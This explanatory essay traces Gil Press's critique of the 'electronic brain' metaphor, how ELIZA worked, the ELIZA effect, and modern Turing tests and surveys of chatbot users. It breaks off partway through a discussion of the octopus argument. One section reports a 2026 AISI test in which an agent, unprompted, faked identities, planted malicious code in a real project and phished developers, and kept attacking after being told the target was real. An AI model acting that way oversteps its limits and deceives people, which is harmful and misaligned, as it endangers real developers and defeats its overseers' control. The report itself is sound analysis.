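# Gil Press on ChatGPT, large language models and the ELIZA effect

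## Gil Press, ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

Gil Press is a Forbes columnist and a historian of information technology. He objects to describing computers as brains and their operations as thinking, a habit about as old as the electronic computer. The best-known evidence of how readily people do this comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in 1966. ELIZA answered typed sentences by matching keywords and rearranging the user's own words, and some users treated it as a listener that understood them. This reaction is now called the ELIZA effect. People began discussing it widely again after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on large language models, in November 2022.

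Press runs two websites, infostory.com and whatsthebigdata.com. In his author's note he takes credit for launching the "Big Data conversation" (big data being the analysis of very large collections of records) and offers writing, research and marketing services. His historical writing tends to start from an anniversary and work forward to the present. This account of his views is based on one such column, *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors* (2018), which he wrote for Forbes and reposted on infostory.com. It follows talk of artificial brains from the computers of the 1940s to deep learning. His later columns on Forbes's site were not accessible, and searches found nothing by him elsewhere from after 2022, so this report does not establish his opinion of ChatGPT.

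### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum ran ELIZA on an IBM mainframe at MIT. The user typed a sentence on a connected typewriter, which printed the reply on the same sheet of paper. The program's subject matter came entirely from scripts, which were separate sets of keywords and rules. The DOCTOR script made ELIZA answer like a psychotherapist. According to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*, other scripts dealt with a poem, the synchronization of clocks and the states of New England.

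In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that reads a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its script's dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary at the time held about fifty. Keywords are ranked, and the program bases its reply on the highest-ranked one it finds. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. Working from "I", the program would produce something dull like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he reasoned that people who talk in universals usually have a particular person or event in mind, so the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". Once it has found a keyword, the program discards everything after the next comma or period, so it only ever works on a single phrase or sentence.

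Then comes the pattern. Weizenbaum's own example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". He asked his readers to imagine a foreigner with a good ear and little English, who catches only "you" and "me". The matching pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, and it splits the sentence into four parts:

1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The pattern has a reply template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence. The program drops the first part, swaps the pronouns and copies the word "hate" unchanged, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It has no entry for what hating is, and the reply would be just as grammatical with "admire" or "have always envied" in the same position.

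"It seems that you hate" has no "me" in it, so it would not match a pattern that requires that word, and the program would try the next pattern filed under "you". The script's writer can make the last pattern match any sentence containing "you". Each pattern also has several templates, which the program uses in rotation to avoid repeating itself too soon.

When the input contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". But whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworked copy of that sentence, which it can print later in response to an input with no keyword. Near the end of Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned at the start. The reply reads like a therapist's insight.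 A year later, Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the exchange depends only on the sentence just before it, and that any further continuity a reader finds there is an illusion.

Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from casting it as a psychotherapist. DOCTOR imitates the school of Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. A script for such a conversation therefore needs no stored facts about the world, because the person at the typewriter supplies the missing knowledge and credits the program with it.

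Historians have lately complicated this picture. In 2021, researchers recovered ELIZA's 411 lines of source code from the MIT archives. *ELIZA Reanimated*, by the team members who got the program running again, reports that it reproduced the published conversation almost exactly. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and on the mental processes of interpretation and misinterpretation it involves. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) likewise object to the popular image of ELIZA as a simple pattern-matching therapist. They have a point about the platform, because by 1967 Weizenbaum had a second version that could calculate. When told that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for its area, it checked whether it should treat the ball as a sphere and then gave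 the figure. But the conversations that made ELIZA famous were with DOCTOR, which ran on keywords and templates, so this research changes our view of Weizenbaum's aims more than our view of the program DOCTOR's users encountered.

### Weizenbaum's change of mind

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by saying that artificial intelligence programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once a program is explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer, he wrote, thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He said he was publishing ELIZA's workings to make readers reassess it in this way.

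Weizenbaum had been thinking along these lines for some years. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a 1962 article in which he described a program that played five-in-a-row. He drily proposed that anyone writing an "artificially intelligent" program could measure its success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. On this view, a program seems intelligent because observers don't understand how it works, and explaining it should remove that impression.

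Weizenbaum's secretary did not fit the theory very well. She had watched him work on the program over a long period, and one day she asked to try it. After a few sentences she said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In the 1967 paper, his first-hand account, Weizenbaum stated explicitly that she knew she was talking to a machine. Later retellings add to this. According to a 2019 IEEE Spectrum history of language processing, students and colleagues confided in the program and continued to feel close to it even after Weizenbaum had explained that it understood nothing. If that is right, it counts directly against the opening of the 1966 paper. The secretary's case alone is weaker evidence, because she asked for privacy only once, and a person might ask for the same before writing in a diary without supposing that the diary understands.

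The 1967 paper gives no sign that the episode alarmed Weizenbaum at the time. He cited it as evidence of how well the program kept up "the illusion of understanding". He criticized DOCTOR on engineering grounds, because it kept the conversation going by hiding its failures, whereas a useful system would have to reveal them. He even said that his newer programs "understood what they were being told", by the ordinary test of asking relevant questions and giving right answers.

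Weizenbaum was similarly mild about the psychiatrists. Kenneth Colby, a practicing psychoanalyst, proposed using conversational programs with real patients. Weizenbaum replied in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field, that some therapeutic use might conceivably come of the work, and that technical obstacles would delay Colby's goal for a very long time. Others warmed to the idea. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of computer terminals, like large telephone booths, offering therapy for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum later spoke much more harshly. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes him as saying in 1984 that he detested computerized psychiatry and, a few years later, calling it "an obscene idea". He told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his real break with his colleagues came over the claim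 that ELIZA had therapeutic value.

Weizenbaum made the break public in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR, and that brief exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Smithsonian magazine dates the last remark to 1976, while Berry dates it to 1967, close to the secretary story. The sentence does not appear in the 1967 paper, and the later date fits the tone of the two texts much better. Weizenbaum's alarm seems to have grown over about a decade. The 1966 paper had already noted that ELIZA shows how easy it is to create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserves belief, and it saw "a certain danger" in that.

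Weizenbaum argued in the book that there are tasks "which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them, so his argument does not depend on ELIZA being crude. In passages that Berry quotes, he allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a court case or a psychiatric assessment, but objected that it would do so on grounds no human being should be willing to accept. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. Better programs do not settle this disagreement, because a clinical trial with good results would have satisfied McCarthy without answering Weizenbaum's objection.

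### What the ELIZA effect is

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its output reads like a person's. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the broader habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose 1995 definition Berry quotes, described it as a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". The words "than is warranted" make the effect a mistake by definition, so anyone who invokes it against a newer program needs to explain how much understanding it would be justified to attribute to that program.

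Programmers once used "ELIZA effect" more loosely. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, defines it as any tendency to attach associations from past experience to a term. For example, nothing about the symbol "+" makes it suitable for addition, but people associate it with adding, and the designer of a programming language can take advantage of that. The effect is often useful in this sense, but the Jargon File adds that it can also blind people to serious shortcomings when they assess an artificial intelligence system.

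It is unclear who coined the name. IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum, while Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011) credits the sociologist Sherry Turkle. The researchers who recovered the code, quoted in Gruber (2026), treat it as a later name for something Weizenbaum had described. They are probably right that the name came later, since the 1967 paper tells the secretary's story without using it. People were using the name in online forums by 1991, and the Jargon File labels it as usage from the AI community, so it may well have arisen among programmers without any single author.

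People often confuse the ELIZA effect with deception. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The secretary did not think ELIZA was human, so the 1962 measure, which counts only observers fooled, would not have counted her. Built In's *What Is the Eliza Effect?* describes participants who had been told that ELIZA was a machine and still sensed a great intelligence behind its replies. Telling users that they are talking to a computer addresses deception but may not reduce the ELIZA effect.

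Emotional attachment is different again, although Weizenbaum's 1976 account describes users both becoming involved with DOCTOR and treating it as a person. Either can occur alone. An engineer may make the error the Jargon File warns about, badly overrating a program's grasp of a problem, without being fond of the program. People also grow attached to many objects that they don't believe can understand anything.

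The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges machine intelligence by whether a person conversing in text can tell the machine from a human. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this "a striking form of Turing's test" and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous, but he had not run such an experiment. In a proper test, the judge has to decide whether the other party is a machine without being told. The ELIZA effect can appear even in someone who knows from the start that it is a machine, so a program could fail every Turing test and still produce the effect.

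### How a large language model differs

A large language model is an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. During training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce its errors. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Discover's *The Year of the AI Conversation* describes ChatGPT's basic task as using probability and training data to predict the text that follows. Mike Loukides, writing for O'Reilly in March 2023, added that ChatGPT was strictly speaking an interface, and that the model behind it, then GPT-3.5, had received further specialized training. The model has no script, and no programmer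 wrote a rule for sentences in which "you" comes before "me". *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* (Floyd, 2023) explains what this means for Weizenbaum's cure. ELIZA gave stable results for the same input, and specialists could explain them from its rules, but even experienced observers cannot predict what ChatGPT will produce, and none of them could write such a system alone. A reader who has followed the "hate me" example could work out ELIZA's reply by hand, but knowing that a language model predicts the next piece of text does not explain in comparable detail why it gave one answer and not another.

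## Press's objection to calling computers brains

Press's 2018 column, *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors*, begins with ENIAC, the 30-ton electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in February 1946, and ends with people who believe that a program that wins at the board game Go can think. Press makes five claims. Journalists presented the first computers to the public as brains. Scientists encouraged them. The scientists' model of the brain was hardly a model of the brain. Influential people equated machine and brain anyway. This mistake, Press thinks, lies behind both the belief that computers think and the fear that they will destroy humanity. The first three claims are fairly well supported, but the last does not follow from them.

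### The "electronic brain" of 1946

Press relies on Martin's *ENIAC* (1995) for his account of the journalists. C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, analyzed the nouns, adjectives and verbs, mostly in the headlines, of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The stories came out of a well-staged press conference. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, while the shell itself would have taken 30 to land. The organizers wanted to win public money for a successor and to answer the scientists who thought ENIAC was a waste. Journalists wrote headlines about an "electronic brain", a "magic brain" and a "wizard". That June, *Mechanix Illustrated* printed a picture of the machine on top of a human brain.

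Press's objection is almost as old as the practice of calling computers brains in headlines. The British physicist Douglas Hartree tried ENIAC and described it in *Nature* as "an electronic calculating machine". When the London *Times* reported on his article under the heading "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to complain, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. Some American papers also avoided the word "brain". The blog post *ENIAC 75* (2021) reproduces an Associated Press story headlined "30-Ton Electronic Calculator Uses Ancient Abacus Principle", and The Pittsburgh Press, in *ENIAC dedicated (2-15-46)* (1946), used "Supercalculator". Both stories were still somewhat sensational, with one calling the machine a monster and the other promising long-range weather forecasts.

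Press also quotes Martin's conclusion that the hyperbole led to "premature enthusiasm" and then to disillusionment and distrust. Headlines record only what newspapers printed, so they can't establish this, and Martin concedes that the press's influence on opinion is hard to assess. The sequence also closely follows one she takes from Dorothy Nelkin's work on interferon, a drug that newspapers hailed as a "magic bullet" in 1980 and had soured on within two years. The same may well have happened with computers, but showing that requires evidence of what readers believed.

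### A deliberately impoverished neuron

Press also holds scientists responsible for the hyperbole, citing the historians Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope. They reject the idea that the media alone produced it and point out that many pioneers, including the mathematician John von Neumann, thought of computers as artificial brains. Von Neumann's report on the EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, compared the computer's components to "the neurons of higher animals".

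The neurons he had in mind came from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron either fires or doesn't. In the simplest case, it fires if the number of active inputs reaches a fixed threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both are active, which is the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". If some inputs can also block firing, a network of these neurons can work out any formula of simple logic. The model is very useful for designing computers, but it leaves out nearly everything about a living cell. McCulloch said that these neurons "were deliberately as impoverished as possible". Press calls the result "simplification squared" and says it rested on very little knowledge of how real brains work.

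He then traces a line from these units to artificial neural networks, to deep learning, and to excited reports of programs "mimicking the brain" when they recognize a cat. He is right to object to those reports. Neither a network's origin in a crude model of a neuron nor its ability to win at Go is a reason to think it works as a brain does.

But the simplicity of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron is no reason to think that a network *can't* do what brains do. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* quotes John McCarthy's version of this point, that "airplanes fly just fine without flapping their wings". Later networks also differ from the 1943 design in that their units typically give graded outputs rather than a yes or no. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem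 in mathematics in May 2026, and whether that solution is correct doesn't depend on how closely the model's units resemble biological neurons.

### Berkeley, Minsky and Weizenbaum's reply

Press gives two main examples of people equating computers with brains. The computer scientist Edmund Berkeley wrote in *Giant Brains or Machines that Think* (1949) that the new machines resembled a brain made of "hardware and wire". Thirty years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, called the brain a computer that merely "happens to be made out of meat".

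Berkeley and Minsky make different claims. Berkeley compares the machine to a brain, but he argues that it "can think" because it calculates, concludes and chooses. Rejecting the comparison does not answer that argument. Minsky's remark is about people, and it would be just as provocative if no computer had ever played Go.

Press had already used both quotations in a 2010 post, *This Day In Information*, prompted by a US stamp that marked ENIAC's fiftieth anniversary with a picture of a brain partly covered in circuit boards. In that post he quoted Weizenbaum in reply. Weizenbaum complained that people who call man a machine mean that human beings are "computable" and no different from other objects, and he blamed the people, not the computers. He recalled Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, shouting at him that knowledge is better than ignorance. "Yes!" Weizenbaum answered. "But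 not at any price." Weizenbaum's moral objection is to how the comparison affects our view of people. The main objection in the 2018 column is that the comparison is false, and someone could accept either objection while rejecting the other.

Press also overstates how widely the idea that computers are brains was accepted. The historians he quotes say the idea "was always controversial" and that most professionals had moved away from it by the 1950s. Press counters with a remark by Minsky and says that very few computer scientists objected to such statements, but one remark is weak evidence for that claim.

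### From Go to the end of humanity

In the last step of the 2018 column, Press writes that equating computers with brains leads clever people to conclude that a computer that wins at Go can think, and that after a few more improvements, computers will decide to destroy humanity. He names nobody who reasons this way, and people can reach both conclusions in other ways.

Newport's *When it Comes to AI* describes a *New Yorker* essay by James Somers that defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. The essay finds something similar in how language models predict text. This definition of thinking may be too broad, but the history of the artificial neuron has no bearing on it.

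A system that can break into computer networks and sometimes does so unasked is likewise a hazard, whether or not anything inside it resembles a brain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between what a model can do and whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and calls the second question much harder. Testers try to answer both questions by putting models in situations and observing what they do.

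Press could make a good reply by giving up the claim about logic and keeping one about psychology, that words set people's expectations before they have seen any evidence. Haigh, one of the ENIAC historians, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column written after ChatGPT's release. He says the people who built neural networks called their work machine learning or deep learning for years, then took up the old name "artificial intelligence" because the public knew it from films. A warning that large language models will kill us all would prompt the question "how, exactly?", he writes, whereas everyone has seen a *Terminator* movie. He also thinks the name misleads customers. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and when the other side challenged them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, which it also made up. Haigh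 argues that users like Schwartz expect ChatGPT to be like the computers in science fiction, which may kill people but get their facts right.

This is a better argument than the one in the 2018 column, though it is hard to prove. Schwartz might have trusted ChatGPT whatever it was called, because its references were so well formatted. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and still wanted to be alone with it, so a misleading label can't be the only cause of the ELIZA effect.

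Words like "thinking" and "reasoning" are also getting harder to avoid. IEEE Spectrum found AI papers "awash with" talk of thought, thinking and reasoning, following a technique called chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem step by step. A "reasoning model" is now a type of product. The Quanta Magazine essayist admits that putting "reasoning" in quotation marks has come to seem "downright churlish", but still suspects that the intuition behind that feeling could be wrong. Whether the models reason is still disputed, but that question concerns how they get their answers, and nobody has to settle first whether they are like brains.

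### Who hyped ChatGPT

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studies ChatGPT roughly as Martin had studied ENIAC. It covers current and archived versions of six chatbots' websites, public statements by 17 prominent figures such as Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis chose the articles by hand from more than 800 search results, then read all the material for recurring metaphors and motifs instead of counting them.

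Four themes came out of this. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. An early ChatGPT page carried the line "Ask me anything!", although the model behind it could not look anything up. The pages for Google's, IBM's and Mistral's chatbots were plainer. Reporters and users dwelt on the uncanny, most famously when the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The *Times* also portrayed competition between companies as a battle, more so than the executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. The fourth theme was talk of salvation and apocalypse, including the 2023 open letters on pausing AI development and on the risk of extinction. Bareis thinks this talk pushed aside questions about who controls the data and the infrastructure.

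Bareis gives Press some support by citing earlier research that traces such hopes and fears to AI experts, from the early 1950s on, rather than to an uninformed public. But none of the four themes is the comparison with the brain. If chatbots could be oversold so thoroughly without that metaphor, dropping it would probably not achieve much.

The study relies on one newspaper, but its definition of hype is a bigger problem. Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the outset, so the method can't identify a bold forecast that was correct. Bareis advises ignoring the people responsible for hype because even criticism gives them the attention they depend on, but this is little help to anyone who needs to find out whether a warning is true.

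In *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why*, written soon after the Bing chatbot appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan also blame both companies and journalists, but they are more forgiving of anthropomorphizing. They think the articles were more balanced than the headlines. Their criticism of companies concerns chatbot design. ChatGPT kept reminding users that it was a language model, which the two found both annoying and helpful, while Bing's chatbot professed goals and desires that have no use in a search engine. They think Microsoft should have trained it not to do this. They make an exception for companion chatbots, which are meant to seem human, and note that users of one, Replika, were devastated when it abruptly dropped its erotic roleplay.

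They also argue that treating a chatbot as a person can be the best way to predict its behavior. Someone who thinks of Bing's chatbot as a moody teenager will know which conversations to avoid. They therefore find "don't anthropomorphize AI" too blunt a message. It also guards only against crediting AI with too much. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the technology journalist Casey Newton has warned skeptics that playing down AI's abilities is risky. The critic Max Read, whom the magazine interviewed, is less impressed by predictions about AI and asks journalists to be precise about what they mean.

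### When "knows" and "believes" are safe

People say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it were a rational agent. It does no harm with a watch, because nobody then expects the watch to correct itself. In 2024, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan advised using "knows" and "believes" of language models in the same way, as a shorthand that everyone recognizes, and becoming careful once somebody might draw conclusions from the literal meaning. That point comes much sooner with a system that converses fluently than with a watch.

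Suppose a chatbot says that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In casual talk it's fine to say that it knows this. If pressed, Shanahan would distinguish the language model from the system built around it. The model by itself predicts that "Burundi" is a likely next word, which in his view is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. One can still say that the model contains the fact, as an encyclopedia does. For belief in the full sense, he thinks a system must be able to check claims against the world and revise them. A system that can consult outside sources, or act through a robot and perceive the results, comes closer to this, so "believes" is less misleading. The rule is therefore less strict for an agent that works on the live internet than for the ChatGPT of 2022.

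### "A severe form of dishonesty"

In July 2026, such agents took what AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a cybersecurity test. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 instances across 122 attempts, all unsuccessful and none known to have caused harm. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*, 17 of the 19 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Record reports that one of Anthropic's agents, without being told to by a human, invented online identities, put malicious code into a real software project and targeted developers with phishing emails.

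Anthropic's wording changed. In August, it wrote of "unauthorized actions on the live internet" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

The later phrase conveys that the method depended on a person forming false beliefs about who was writing and what the code was for, which the earlier phrase leaves out. "Unauthorized action" would also describe an agent scanning a server without permission. Readers need to know the difference because a safeguard against forbidden network connections may not stop an agent from lying to people through a permitted one.

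The word "dishonesty" may wrongly imply a state of mind, since a dishonest person knows the truth and means to mislead someone real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers, who were not sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action" or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The testers themselves couldn't pose the question without the words "understood" and "believed". If the model's outputs treated the developers as characters in an exercise, the conduct is closer to bluffing in a game, though the bluff was very badly judged.

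Later evidence weakens that excuse. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This combination would look like bad faith in a human being, but in a language model it may only show that the process that produces good answers to ethical questions has little control over what the agent does in the middle of a task. "Dishonesty" also suggests a settled character trait, which is a lot to infer from a test with the cyber safeguards off.

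The milder words "unsanctioned" and "unauthorized" are not neutral either, because they imply that the agent crossed a line. Axios reports that the testers deliberately gave the models internet access and did not tell them to avoid it. A fairer description would be that the model, without instructions to do so, used false identities to try to get malicious code past a real developer, and kept attacking in replays after researchers told it the target was real. This description includes the deception, which "unauthorized actions" omits, without presuming a motive. Deception doesn't require dishonest intent, since even an orchid can deceive a male wasp by looking like a female.

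Haigh would have grounds to suspect "critihype", a word he borrows for an industry's habit of advertising its products by warning how dangerous they are, because a machine capable of severe dishonesty sounds impressive. But his test for such warnings was whether anyone could explain "how, exactly?", and AISI had already published that explanation in August.

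## Whether ChatGPT repeats ELIZA, and what models understand

People were comparing ChatGPT with ELIZA within months of ChatGPT's release. Axios' *ChatGPT's edge* (February 2023) attributed part of the excitement about generative AI to the ELIZA effect, and explained the effect by human perception. People see a face in two dots and a circle, and they hear a person in a conversation just as readily. The article recalled Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA program was sentient, and predicted more such cases. Floyd also compared ChatGPT with ELIZA in 2023, and mentioned a reaction from the 1960s that the story of Weizenbaum's secretary leaves out. Many people overrated ELIZA technically as well as emotionally, expecting it to grow into a general method for understanding language.

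The argument behind these comparisons usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. People credited ELIZA with understanding.
2. ELIZA had none.
3. People react to ChatGPT in the same way.
4. So their reaction is no evidence that ChatGPT understands anything.

This conclusion follows if "in the same way" means that people would react like this whether or not ChatGPT understood. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. People reacted this way to ELIZA, which didn't understand them. If that reaction is equally likely with or without understanding, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that ChatGPT understood should still think so after watching a friend confide in it.

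If people see understanding in a program whether or not it is there, their impression that ChatGPT understands is no evidence that it does, but it is also no evidence that it doesn't. Concluding that ChatGPT understands nothing requires another premise, that it resembles ELIZA in whatever kept ELIZA from understanding. Floyd herself writes of a "vast technological gap" between the two. *AI and its consequences for the written word* likewise argues that inferring intelligence from a well-written answer is invalid, though the answer may still come from something intelligent.

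Critics sometimes draw more from the ELIZA effect than it can support. Disconnect's *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* cites it in dismissing the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The effect may explain why people find such warnings easy to believe, but it can't show that they are wrong.

### ELIZA in a modern Turing test

Experiments can at least partly test the third premise. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, have included ELIZA in Turing tests of language models for several years. Their 2023 paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported that ELIZA passed as human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, in 20%. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% with its best prompt, and people in 66%. Their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported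 similar pass rates from a controlled experiment, with 22% for ELIZA, 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

In both of those tests, the interrogator talked to one partner at a time and could have called every partner human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used Turing's original arrangement, which is harder for the machine. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program at once on a split screen, knowing that one of them was a program, and had to choose the human after five minutes. The 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 usable games. ELIZA ran the DOCTOR script. Some of the language models got a minimal prompt telling them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

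A second experiment used only online participants and lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Random guessing would give each program a score of 50%.

| Program | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 38% | not tested |
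| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | not tested |

When given a persona, the models passed for human far more often than ELIZA did, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. A general tendency to mistake talking machines for people can't explain this, because the same interrogators usually recognized ELIZA as a machine. So the third premise is false of these models when it comes to passing for human.

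The bottom two rows make it harder to treat the results as a measure of understanding. Interrogators picked GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally often, although GPT-4o can write a working program or translate a letter and ELIZA can do neither. This is partly because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a partner *not* knowing something, so to pass, a model has to hide much of what it can do. Bergen, of UC San Diego, said in the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

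ELIZA's 23% is also a poor measure of the ELIZA effect. A forced choice gives ELIZA half of all the blind guesses, and many of the people who chose it deliberately did so because it didn't behave like an AI. One thought it was being sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI "would be so rude". These participants knew what modern chatbots sound like and noticed that DOCTOR, which answers questions with questions, sounds different, whereas users at MIT in the 1960s credited the program with understanding them.

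Weizenbaum hoped that explaining a program would dispel its magic. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but in the 2026 experiments, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this is only suggestive, and the authors would like to see a test with real experts.

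### What users say in surveys

A Turing test leaves out users who know they are talking to a machine, and surveys come closer to covering them. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers Americans who use chatbots for at least one social or personal purpose, a broad definition that includes amusement and fits 27% of adult internet users. Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 of these people in May for the study. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, 39% that it understands them better than most people do, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. The 43% would be about 12% of all adult internet users, not counting anyone outside the group who might have agreed.

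Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* reported a much higher figure, saying that two-thirds of respondents seemed to believe ChatGPT was conscious. But the survey behind the article, published in 2024 by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, counted everyone who allowed some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, which is a much weaker opinion. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which most users granted at least some degree of consciousness to GPT-3, and even to a robot vacuum cleaner. It adds that people generally rate the sentience of AI far below that of living things.

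People's answers to pollsters may also differ from what they think. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that researchers tend to treat the two as the same. It also separates direct statements ("ChatGPT is conscious") from indirect ones such as "it cares", which only imply consciousness. A person who agrees that AI "understands me" may mean that its advice suited her situation. One of Elon University's respondents wrote that AI doesn't care about its users but is "good at making me feel like it does", and Weizenbaum's secretary might have said something similar about ELIZA.

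*Digital Companionship* (2025) offers some of the best support for the argument's conclusion. It compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, the companion chatbot, and found that Replika's users rated their chatbot's sentience more than a standard deviation higher. Hardly anyone would call Replika the more capable program, but its makers designed it to seem like a friend, and people who want a friend choose it. If ratings of sentience depend this much on design and on who is using the program, they are a bad guide to what the program understands.

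The third premise is therefore only loosely true. Some people credit chatbots with understanding and care, as some of ELIZA's users did. But nobody surveyed ELIZA's users, so claims that the effect has grown stronger since 1966 have no baseline.

### The octopus argument

Skeptics who want to show that language models understand nothing need an argument about the models themselves. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known one in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and New York Magazine's profile of Bender, *You Are Not a Parrot*, opens with it.

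Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back general praise, since B used to reply that way to similar news. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to send.

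Bender and Koller hold that meaning connects words with something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. In their view, a system that learns only from the form of language, the sequences of words, has no access to those intentions and so can't learn meaning. They explain that the reply about the catapult satisfied A because A supplied its meaning, much as DOCTOR's users did with the program's replies.

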